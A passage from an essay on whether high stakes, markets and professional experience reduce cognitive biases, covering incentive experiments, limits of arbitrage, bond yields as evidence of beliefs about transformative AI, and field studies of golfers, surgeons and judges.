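Before seeing these results, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with training in experimental economics tried to predict them. They knew how the unpaid students had done, and on average they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the actual result, and 90% of those misses were too optimistic. But they correctly predicted that the errors would not disappear.

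The experiment rules out a benefit more firmly for some tasks than for others. For the two abstract tasks, paying 100 times as much could have added three or four points at most. For base rates with counts and a diagram, the share of correct answers could have risen from 25% to 43%. Across all the tasks except anchoring, the estimated gain was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Most of that gain came from the Cognitive Reflection Test.

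How a problem was presented mattered much more than the money. With the small bonus, 59% of students solved the Wason task about the bar and 19% solved the abstract one, although they spent less time on the bar version. This is good evidence that the main difficulty was knowing how to look at the problem. Enke and colleagues also found that, among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. That figure is weaker evidence, because the students who took longest may have been struggling.

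Afterwards, the students rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 7. Confidence averaged 6.2 for the Wason tasks and 5.3 for the base-rate problems, and hardly changed with the size of the bonus. The students may have sensed that more effort wouldn't help, or they may have been too sure of their answers to look for a mistake.

### Which tasks respond to pay

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied participants' pay. The most common result was that higher pay did not change average performance. They treated effort as labour and know-how as "cognitive capital", and argued that effort improves performance only when people have the know-how the task needs.

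Pay helped most with tasks that mainly needed attention. In one study, people read a list of 28 checks a company might use against accounting errors. Those who earned ten cents per item, plus a chance of a prize, later recalled 12.0 checks on average, while those on a flat fee recalled 9.8. When they only had to recognise the checks on a new list, pay made almost no difference. Pay also did little when a task was so easy that nearly everyone succeeded, or so hard that almost nobody knew how to begin.

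The review found that pay had mixed effects on biases. In one anchoring study, probability estimates were 23.5 points higher after a high starting number than after a low one when nobody was paid for accuracy. The gap fell to 16 points when the best performers shared a prize, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. Most of the improvements in the review came from introducing some pay, and few came from raising it further. Hypothetical questionnaires may therefore exaggerate some biases, but there is less reason to expect a bias that persists under ordinary laboratory pay to disappear at higher stakes.

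Extra effort can also make performance worse. In one study, students predicted which of their peers had won honours and were given a simple formula that they knew was right 70% of the time. Those paid for accuracy relied on the formula less and did slightly worse. In another study, people tried to discover which sequences of lever presses earned a reward. Those who had already trained on the task found 80% of the rules when unpaid and 63% when paid for each success. Newcomers did equally well either way. High stakes may therefore lead experienced people to fall back on habits that no longer work.

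Pay can also help some people more than others. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study of three classic errors, including the sunk-cost effect, in which a small payment reduced the overall error rate only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored high on "perceptual differentiation", which Camerer and Hogarth call one measure of intelligence, the rate fell from 44% to 21%. Experience tended to substitute for pay. In one study of experimental markets, pay made prices less variable when the traders were inexperienced but had little effect when they were experienced. The Nairobi students may therefore be a poor guide to how a trained statistician would respond to high stakes, but they are a better guide to how people would respond if they had never learned to combine a base rate with new evidence. Many of the doctors who misjudged the hypothetical disease seem to belong to that group.

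Even when pay did not change the average answer, it often reduced the spread. In one study, people stated what they would pay for a ticket worth $3, and raising the penalty for a mistake halved the standard deviation of their bids without shifting the mean. Paid participants probably give fewer thoughtless answers. High stakes can therefore remove much of the noise from a group's judgments without reducing its bias.

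Camerer and Hogarth offered what they called a provocative conjecture, that no replicated study had shown people breaking a principle of rational choice at low stakes but following it at high stakes. But their review was informal. They included studies they happened to know of, along with those in four leading economics journals, and counted results without pooling them. Many of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

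### Choices that change with the stakes

Stakes change behaviour in some experiments, but often because people want something different when the money is real. According to Camerer and Hogarth, people who play gambles for money usually take fewer risks than those who only imagine playing. They also keep more for themselves when they divide real money with a stranger. Neither change corrects a mistake, since it is reasonable to be more careful with a month's wages than with a dollar, and people may like to appear generous when it costs them nothing.

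In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Refusing a 20% share costs $2 when the sum is $10 and $200 when it is $1,000, so someone who rejects that share as insulting in the small game may well accept it in the large one. Six of the studies Camerer and Hogarth counted found that the stakes had no effect on play, but Enke and colleagues cite later experiments with larger sums in which players acted more like purely self-interested people.

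Higher stakes can also bring play closer to equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. One experiment with Chinese students and factory managers modelled a planner who raises a firm's quota when the firm reports high output, so highly productive firms do better to hide their productivity. Raising the top payment from 30 to 150 yuan, when a manager earned about 100 yuan a day, increased the share of these strategic choices from 50% to 60%. But practice reduced the effect of the extra money, and describing the game in terms of factories and quotas had a similar effect to higher pay. Money seems to have been one of several ways to help players understand the game.

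In at least one classic problem, higher stakes make choices less consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in 1953. In one version, people first choose between 10,000 shillings for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 10,000, a 10% chance of 50,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of 10,000 and a 10% chance of 50,000. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of 10,000 removed from both options, so the theory requires anyone who takes the certain money in the first pair to take the 11% chance in the second. Many people take the certain money and then the 10% chance of 50,000.

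Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, gave this problem to students in the same Nairobi laboratory, with prizes of either 100 and 500 shillings or 10,000 and 50,000. Departures from the theory were more common at the higher stakes. This makes sense if people dislike the 1% risk of ending up with nothing, because few would worry about losing 100 shillings (about 80 cents), but 10,000 was a month's income for the median participant. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, examined 83 experiments and found the pattern fragile, though more likely when the payoffs were high and hypothetical. Gneezy and colleagues point out that the problem has no objectively correct answer, but their result still counts against the general claim that high stakes make people follow the theory.

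Researchers disagree about whether imagined stakes can stand in for real ones. Gneezy and colleagues found that large hypothetical prizes predicted choices over large real prizes better than small real prizes did. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* cites Holt and Laury's 2002 experiments, in which neither hypothetical choices nor small real gambles predicted well how people would handle larger sums. Fitzgerald, an economist in Amsterdam, objects that even if people give the same answers on average with real and imaginary money, the effect of changing the wording could still differ between the two settings. Framing effects are effects of wording, so a hypothetical vignette may predict the average choice accurately but not the size of the bias.

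### Choking under pressure

Very large rewards can make performance worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009) with 87 people in a rural Indian town. Each participant played six games of memory, dexterity and puzzle-solving, for a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The largest prize was not far below the 495 rupees the average person in rural India spent in a month. Players offered the small and medium prizes earned 35% and 37% of the maximum available to them, while those offered the largest earned 20%. In a game of fitting nine metal pieces into a frame, a quarter of those playing for 4 rupees reached the top level, but nobody playing for 400 did.

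In a second experiment, on 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the effect of a larger prize depended on the task. The students had four minutes to press two keys alternately as often as possible, and four minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to ten. When the top prize rose from $30 to $300, they did better at pressing keys and worse at finding pairs. In a third experiment, students in Chicago earned 33 cents for each anagram they solved. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three when working privately and 0.67 when the others were watching. Ministers and surgeons may be more likely to face pressure from an audience than from a cash prize.

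These were small experiments, and most of the participants were new to the games. *The roles of selection and practice* (2024) reports that large rewards produced better average performance than smaller ones when people had chosen the task or practised it beforehand. Most professionals have done both, so we shouldn't assume that they choke as the Indian villagers did. They have less protection in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed.

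The Nairobi students did not measurably choke, although their bonus was similar in size relative to their income. This may be because they had plenty of time. Ariely and colleagues set strict time limits or allowed only a fixed number of tries, whereas no student in Nairobi used all of the 100 minutes allowed.

### What a one-session bonus leaves out

Someone facing a major decision outside the laboratory can usually do more than think for two extra minutes. A company considering a takeover can hire an analyst, build a spreadsheet and postpone the vote, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. The students in Nairobi learned about their bonus moments before the questions appeared, and had to answer alone. Camerer and Hogarth pointed out that laboratory experiments with pay generally measure what people can do with the knowledge they bring with them. Such experiments may therefore understate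 the effect of incentives on people who have time to take classes, seek advice or practise.

Real stakes can also affect decisions made years later. Someone may spend a decade learning a profession because of its large salary, and can then use that skill in every later decision, including those with little at stake. An experiment that varies only the bonus for the current task cannot detect this effect.

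Andersen, Mukherjee and Nielsen (2022), in *Stakes and mistakes*, studied what happens when people do have time and can seek help. They used Danish official records to follow more than 65,000 people who received an inheritance after a parent's sudden death. In the top quarter, the inheritance averaged three times the person's annual income. Many who had been managing sums too small to matter much now had much of their lifetime wealth at stake.

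Of the investors studied, 55% made the mistake of holding only Danish shares, which left them needlessly exposed to a single small economy. Denmark makes up less than 1% of the world's stock market. Each million kroner of inheritance (about €134,000) reduced the proportion making this mistake by only 0.7 percentage points, even after five years. The fees people paid for index funds, which track a market, hardly changed.

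Wealthy Danes make fewer of these mistakes, but they also tend to have more education and other advantages. To separate the effect of the money, Andersen and colleagues compared heirs whose parents left similar fortunes but who had different numbers of siblings to share them with. They also compared heirs from families of the same size, some of whom had lost an adult sibling before the parent died and so inherited more. In both comparisons, the effect of the money remained small.

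This evidence weakens the argument that real stakes would lead people to better methods, because the heirs had years to find one. The larger inheritances did help financially literate people more, which again suggests that effort needs knowledge to be effective. But these were private investors, and an investor who holds only Danish shares gets no clear sign that this is a mistake. The study provides little evidence on whether a pension fund's professional staff, and a board that can question its choices, would prevent such mistakes.

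People can also decline to answer, an option the Nairobi students lacked. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports experiments that varied both the money at stake and whether participants saw advice from an AI system. Stakes made participants more willing to say "I don't know", by about the same amount with or without the advice. Stakes did not change how often participants without advice were correct, as in most of the Nairobi tasks, but participants who saw advice relied on it less and gave more correct answers when money was at stake.

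Willingness to admit not knowing may be more useful in an organisation than in a laboratory, because an official who admits it can ask someone who knows. But when participants had no AI advice, higher stakes also made them more confident in their answers without making them more accurate, and people who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to consult an adviser.

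## Judging whether a market would correct the bias

People rarely gain knowledge they lack just because the stakes are high, but in a market one person's ignorance may not matter much. If a trader who neglects base rates offers too much for a share, someone who knows better can sell it to them. An economist can therefore accept the results of every experiment described so far and still doubt that biases distort prices.

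### Averaging, arbitrage and ruin

Averaging traders' estimates could provide part of the correction, but it reduces only their independent errors and leaves any bias they share. If 100 traders make independent errors of about $20 in valuing a share worth $100, their average estimate will typically be off by about $2. But if they have all read the same optimistic forecast and add $10 to their estimates, the average will be about $110.

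Arbitrage, which means trading against a mispriced asset to profit when its price returns to value, can remove a shared error. Even one trader can do this by selling a share worth $100 at $110 until the price falls. That trader has to know the value, have enough money, find shares to sell and be able to wait.

Biased traders might also lose so much money that they no longer have much effect on prices. Milton Friedman used this argument in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates* (1953) to answer the fear that speculators would make currencies swing more widely. He argued that speculators can in general do that only if they buy a currency when it is expensive and sell it when it is cheap, which loses money. Such losses correct a bias only if biased traders earn less than others and are not replaced by newcomers with the same bias. The process can also take a long time. If biased traders start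 with half the money in a market and fall 2% further behind the others each year, they still hold about 35% of it after 30 years.

### How a trader who is right can go broke

Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $120. A trader with $2,000 borrows 100 shares and sells them for $12,000, which the broker holds as security. If the price falls to $100, she buys the shares back for $10,000 and doubles her money.

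But suppose the price rises to $140 first. Buying the shares back now costs $14,000, which wipes out her $2,000, so the broker closes the trade. A month later the price falls to $100. She lost her money even though she was right about the value, and her forced purchase pushed the price up when it was already furthest above that value. If she had sold only 50 shares, she could have kept the trade open and made $1,000, but she would have put half as much downward pressure on the price.

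De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) called this danger noise-trader risk in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. The people whose mistakes moved the price to $120 may make a bigger mistake tomorrow. In their model, informed traders dislike risk and can't wait indefinitely, so they bet only modestly against the error. The model also weakens Friedman's argument that mistaken traders go broke. Traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset, and if it pays a higher return to compensate for its risk, they can earn more on average than the informed traders.

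Most professional arbitrageurs have a further problem because they trade with other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Shleifer and Vishny pointed out that clients judge a fund by its recent results. When the price goes from $120 to $140, the potential profit from betting against it doubles, but clients see a loss and withdraw their money. Funds may therefore have the least capital when prices are most wrong.

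Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow shares. A monthly fee of 2% of the $120 price would cancel out the expected $20 profit in a little over eight months. Investors who buy an underpriced share pay no such fee, so arbitrage should correct pessimism more easily than optimism.

### When it pays to copy the mistake

A biased minority can have a large effect on a market if everyone else does better by acting like that minority. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985) showed this in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*. For example, ten firms charge $100. The money supply then halves, so the right price is now $50, but two firms don't notice and keep charging $100.

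If each firm's best price doesn't depend on the others' prices, the eight alert firms charge $50 and the average price is $60. If a firm instead does best by staying near the average, setting its price at 80% of the average plus 20% of $50, the alert firms charge about $72 and the average is about $78. Although only one-fifth of the firms made the mistake, the average has moved less than half of the way to $50. If firms gain by moving against the average, cutting their price from $50 by 80 cents for every dollar that the average is above $50, the alert firms charge about $45 and the average is about $56.

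Fehr and Tyran (2008) found the same contrast in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, in which participants set prices for imaginary firms and knew in advance about a change in the money supply. Prices adjusted extremely quickly when participants gained by moving their prices against the others', and very slowly when they gained by moving with them. Expectations also differed, as participants who gained by matching the others kept expecting prices close to the old ones.

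Share markets can correct overpricing or add to it. A trader who plans to hold a share for its dividends gains by selling when others overpay. But one who plans to sell next week gains by buying now if others are about to overpay even more, so a well-informed trader may help to inflate a price that she knows is too high.

### Markets in the laboratory

Colin Camerer directly tested how traders use base rates in *Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?* (1987). An experimenter chose one of two cages of balls, X with a 60% chance and Y with a 40% chance. One-third of the balls in X and two-thirds of the balls in Y were red. The traders saw three balls drawn from the chosen cage, each put back before the next draw, and then traded an asset whose payoff depended on which cage had been chosen.

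A sample of two red balls and one black one exactly matches the contents of cage Y. By Bayes' rule, the chance of Y is then 57%, but someone who ignored the 60:40 starting odds would say 67%. Prices settled near the Bayesian level, though they were still slightly off in the direction of the bias when a sample matched one of the cages. This error was smaller when the traders had experience of such markets. This is good evidence that trading can reduce base-rate neglect, at least where the problem repeats many times and traders soon learn which cage the balls came from.

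Vernon Smith, who thought that repeated market transactions could weaken biases, also ran the best-known experiments in which prices strayed far from an asset's value. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations* (1988), Smith, Suchanek and Williams had participants trade an asset that they all knew would pay a random dividend, averaging 24 cents, in each of 15 periods. The asset was therefore worth $3.60 at the start and lost 24 cents of value every period. They ran 22 experiments, some of them longer, and in 14 the price climbed above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed.

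When the same people trade the same asset for a third time, its price usually stays close to its value. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005), in *Bubbles and Experience*, replaced some of the experienced traders with novices, and bubbles remained small even when only a third of the traders were experienced. But Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, brought bubbles back among experienced traders by giving them more cash and making the dividends more variable. The traders had apparently learned about one market, much as List's card traders learned about swapping goods, and a change in conditions, such as the change a new technology brings, could undo some of the benefit.

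### Prices outside the laboratory

A real price is usually hard to prove wrong, because nobody knows the right one. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes a rare exception. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so the Palm shares due on each 3Com share were worth about $143, yet a 3Com share cost $81.81. Investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with cash in the bank, at about minus $61 a share.

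Traders could profit from the error, and help correct it, by buying one 3Com share and selling 1.5 Palm shares short. Hundreds of people knew this and many traders tried it, but so few Palm shares were in public hands that borrowing them was difficult and expensive. The gap took about two months to close.

Other errors fade once people know about them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 characteristics that researchers had reported as predictors of share returns. The profit from trading on them was 26% lower after the period the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the original findings were probably flukes, which would explain at least part of the first drop. The further drop suggests that traders read the research and acted on it. But 42% of the profit remained after publication,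 and more remained in shares that are costly to trade, where the limits of arbitrage should matter most.

Bettors on horse races overvalue outsiders, an error known as the favourite-longshot bias, even though each race settles their bets within minutes, which should help correct it. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) reports that in American races from 1992 to 2001, random bets lost about 23% of the money staked. Bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%, while bets on favourites lost about 5.5%. A clever bettor can therefore lose less by backing favourites but can't make a profit that way, because the racetrack keeps a share of all bets. Bettors at the track also can't sell outsiders short.

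Eugene Fama defended market efficiency, the view that prices already reflect the available information, in *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1998). He argued that every test of whether prices are wrong also tests a model of what they should be. A profit that looks free may be payment for a risk that the model leaves out. Fama also noted that reported overreactions are about as common as reported underreactions, as one would expect if many were due to chance. Most professional fund managers fail to beat a simple index after costs, which is hard to explain if large errors are easy to exploit.

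This reply works well against many of the 97 predictors, but not against Palm, whose mispricing can be shown by arithmetic, without a model of risk. Palm's price was absurd even though traders couldn't easily profit from it, so the fact that professionals can't beat prices doesn't show that prices are right.

### Interest rates and beliefs about AI

If prices reflect what informed people think, they might reveal what investors believe about AI without anyone having to ask. The most developed version of this idea uses real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. In a standard model, the real rate on a safe loan is roughly

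r = ρ + γg − ½γ²s² + δ

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, s is uncertainty about that growth, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no uncertainty or extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. People who expect to be richer want to spend some of that money now, so lenders can charge more. A 2% yearly chance of extinction adds two percentage points, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see.

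In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Writers in this debate use "transformative AI" to mean AI that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

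If the model is right, low long-term rates are strong evidence that investors did not think extinction or AI-driven abundance probable, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 10% or at zero. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth nothing to its owner if humanity is extinct by then, and almost nothing if AI has made everything abundant. If investors give these outcomes a combined chance of 10%, the bond's price falls by 10%, which adds −ln(0.9)/30, or only 0.35 percentage points, to the yearly yield. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Rates are a better test of predictions that either outcome will come soon, since a 10% chance within five years would add 2.1 points to a five-year yield.

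The model may also be wrong about the direction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brings many new kinds of goods, an extra dollar could still be valuable to people who are already rich, so they would have less reason to borrow.

Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much the predicted effect of AI on interest rates depends on the assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the automated labour, and finds that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates substantially. The later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows households to differ in other ways, and finds that the safe rate falls to nearly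 zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. This can happen, for example, if AI makes the owners of risky assets rich while the people who buy safe bonds save more because they expect to lose income.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tried to get around the problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by examining the yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

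Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. It did around the time of 17 releases. Yields fell mainly around those releases, and the changes around the other 13 could have been chance. This makes a coincidence less likely, although the evidence depends on the period chosen. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value for all 30 releases was 0.04 using 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 0.13 using 30.

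Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, criticise such long periods because they can include unrelated economic news. They instead used three-day windows around 26 AI releases to measure changes in the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows. The direction is the same as before, but only one of the four falls is significant at the usual 5% level. The estimates also fell by 0.23 percentage points on average around meetings of the US central bank, so the pattern is not unique to AI releases.

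If a release makes people expect faster growth or fear extinction more, the simple model implies a rise, not a fall. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, for the model to fit, each release would have had to lower investors' expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lower the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or boundless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which is about 59% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond traders thought this in November 2022.

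Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether extinction or abundance could be the whole explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay out on the same date. Both are worthless if nobody is alive to spend the money, so a change in the chance of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion. The ratio between the prices changed at long maturities, so something else must also have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

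Yields could also fall because investors expect more growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that good news about AI makes government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt, which was worth about $32 trillion. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

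*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only the developer can run, and rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. An explanation that treats all AI progress as the same kind of news can't account for this difference.

### The rise in rates since 2020

Real rates are no longer low. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 3%, close to its highest in 18 years. The ten-year real yield reached 2.91% on 2 December, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the 2023 argument holds, investors might now be taking transformative AI more seriously.

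Interest rates may have a more ordinary explanation. Investors told Robertson that technology companies and governments were borrowing so much that bond buyers could demand higher returns. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Fund managers in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) also described this competition for lenders' money. If they are right, AI is raising rates because data centres are expensive to build, whatever lenders think about extinction or explosive growth.

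Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government deficits, rather than AI borrowing, are holding up long-term yields. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, these yields hardly moved, although one would expect them to fall if AI borrowing were the cause. This is a sensible test, but a single week is weak evidence because other news could have hidden the effect.

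Christensen and Rudebusch looked at a longer period and could not explain most of the rise. Their estimates of the natural rate rose by 1.16 points on average from their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of this, while AI releases and central bank meetings pushed the estimates down. Investors may absorb news about AI gradually, between releases, so the study doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the rise. But much of the rise came before or soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when most investors had given AI little thought.

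The events around releases therefore moderately support the claim that bond investors respond to news about AI. Neither the low rates of 2023 nor the high rates of 2026 can show how likely investors think transformative AI is.

### What AI share prices reveal

Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting response to the releases in the S&P 500 index of large American companies or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Share prices are also an indirect guide, because they depend on both expected profits and how much investors will value those profits when they arrive.

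Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, shows how fear could make AI shares expensive. AI agents, working from Chen's outline, wrote all of the paper except its preface. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the fraction that goes to ordinary investors, who end up 25% poorer. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by only 20%. Ordinary investors therefore buy AI shares as insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of such a leap, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends.

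So investors could pay high prices for AI shares because they expect AI to make them rich or because they fear that it will make them poor. But in the model, the extra price of AI shares shrinks as the leap becomes more likely to kill everyone, because the shares are worthless as insurance if nobody survives to collect.

### Where no trade can help

Most of the decisions in the earlier experiments have no market price, so traders can't profit by correcting them. If an anchor leads a judge to add three months to a sentence, nobody can shorten it by betting that it is too long. Traders can't correct a doctor's overestimate of the chance of cancer either. A prediction market could put a price on the forecast behind a minister's decision, but the minister could ignore it.

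A market can price a mistake without correcting it. When an overconfident chief executive pays too much for another company, shareholders can sell, and the lower share price may be an accurate estimate of the damage, but the takeover still happens. Efficient share prices are therefore not evidence that the people who run the companies are unbiased.

Extinction is a special case because traders who foresaw it could never collect. Suppose a contract pays $100 in 2050 if humanity survives. Someone who is certain of survival and someone who puts it at 50% would each pay as much for this contract as for an ordinary bond that pays $100 on the same day, since neither could use the money if humanity went extinct. Nobody could therefore learn anything about the risk by comparing the two prices.

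The pessimist can still borrow money and spend it now, which Chow and colleagues argue should raise interest rates. But one person can't borrow enough to move the whole market. To do that, the pessimist would have to sell long-term bonds short, which is profitable only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to enjoy the profit. If they came to accept a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would fall by about 10%. If they stayed calm until the end, the pessimist would pay the costs of the trade for years and gain nothing. The trader who sold the $120 share could at least hope to be proved right in time and make a profit.

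Contracts can still pay out after a catastrophe that leaves survivors, unlike after extinction. Andrews and Farboodi note that people who fear a disaster they would survive want safe assets for the hard years afterwards, which pushes safe interest rates down, while fear of extinction pushes them up. If investors feared both, the two effects could cancel out and leave rates unchanged.

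## Finding the bias in real high-stakes decisions

Hospitals, courts and sports leagues keep records of high-stakes decisions that people made at work and that no trader could correct. Researchers using these records can't assign ages to patients the way an experimenter assigns different wordings to students. Instead, they look for a feature of the situation that should make no difference, such as whether a patient is just under or just over 80, and test whether decisions change with it.

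This comparison works only if the cases on either side are otherwise alike. The feature may signal something a sensible person would respond to, different kinds of case may end up on each side of it, or the decision-maker may have seen something the records leave out. Even when a study rules out these problems, it usually shows only that the decisions are inconsistent. If surgeons operate less often on patients who have just turned 80, they may be operating on too few 80-year-olds or too many 79-year-olds.

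### Putting for par

The player who takes the fewest strokes over 72 holes usually wins a professional golf tournament, so a stroke saved on one hole is worth the same as a stroke saved on any other. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional typically needs, but par doesn't affect who wins. A golfer who cares about par anyway may feel a missed putt for par as a loss, and a missed putt for a birdie (one stroke under par) as only a missed gain. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, would then lead golfers to concentrate harder on par putts than on birdie putts.

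Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, analysed 2.5 million putts by 421 professional golfers, using laser measurements of where each ball started and stopped. From the same distance, they made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than par putts.

A par putt is more likely than a birdie putt to be the player's second on that green, so the player may have learned something about the slope. Allowing for earlier putts by the player and a playing partner reduced one estimate of the gap from 3.6 percentage points to 2.6. Birdie putts might also start from more awkward places, so Pope and Schweitzer paired par and birdie putts that started within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round. In these 2,828 pairs, golfers made 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts. Awkward starting places also wouldn't explain why the gap narrowed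 from 3.8 points in the first round to 2.1 in the last, when players probably compare themselves more with their rivals than with par.

The hardest alternative explanation to dismiss is that players learn from the approach shot, which brings the ball to the green. Par putts tend to follow shorter approaches, and a player standing closer may see more of how the ball rolls. When Pope and Schweitzer kept only putts that followed very long approaches, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. It was still statistically significant, but most of the original effect had disappeared. They suggest that players may expect to beat par on holes where long approaches lead to birdie putts, which would make par matter less. That is possible, but the safe claim is a gap of between half a point and three points.

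Golfers in these records took about 1.6 putts per hole, and 40% of putts were for birdie, which makes about 47 birdie putts in a tournament. Missing an extra 2% of them adds nearly one stroke to a golfer's score, and missing an extra 0.7% adds a third of a stroke. The average purse was about $5 million in 2008 and the winner typically took 18% of it, so a single stroke could cost a golfer a lot of money.

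### A patient's eightieth birthday

Doctors may see the same kind of gap between ages 79 and 80 that Lyft passengers saw between $7.99 and $8. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to study patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of those admitted before the birthday and 5.3% of those admitted after. Clinical guidelines gave no reason to operate less at 80, and the researchers found no such gap around the 77th to 79th or 81st to 83rd birthdays.

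The difference of 1.7 points has a margin of error of about one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is harder to rule out. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, but 5,036 patients arrived after the birthday and 4,426 before it, a much larger imbalance than chance would produce. If the later group includes the birthday itself, it covers fifteen days instead of fourteen, which would explain about half of the surplus. If none of the extra patients would have had surgery at any age, the gap among the others would be about one point.

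The 30-day death rate was also higher after the birthday, at 19.8% compared with 17.7%. The missing operations can't account for all of that difference, because even if every one would have saved a life, 1.7 fewer operations per 100 patients would mean only 1.7 more deaths. Chance, other differences in treatment or differences between the patients must explain the rest. Olenski and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully rule out confounding. George Tolis, a cardiac surgeon quoted in PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag might influence who undergoes heart surgery*, doubted that the analysis was detailed enough to show whether he should worry.

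Recent experience can influence doctors as well. Dan Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied about 7,400 doctors who treated American veterans for shortness of breath. The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed a patient with a blood clot in the lungs, the doctor's rate of testing breathless patients for clots was 1.4 percentage points higher; the average rate was 9%. Ly found no clear increase over the following 50 days. If doctors had reasonably learned a lasting lesson from the case, their testing should have stayed high. The study doesn't show whether the extra tests were wasteful or whether doctors normally test too little.

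### Avoiding streaks

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after several heads in a row a fair coin is more likely to land on tails. Someone who thinks this way about cases may feel uneasy after approving two in a row and look harder for a reason to refuse the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found this pattern among loan officers, American asylum judges and baseball umpires.

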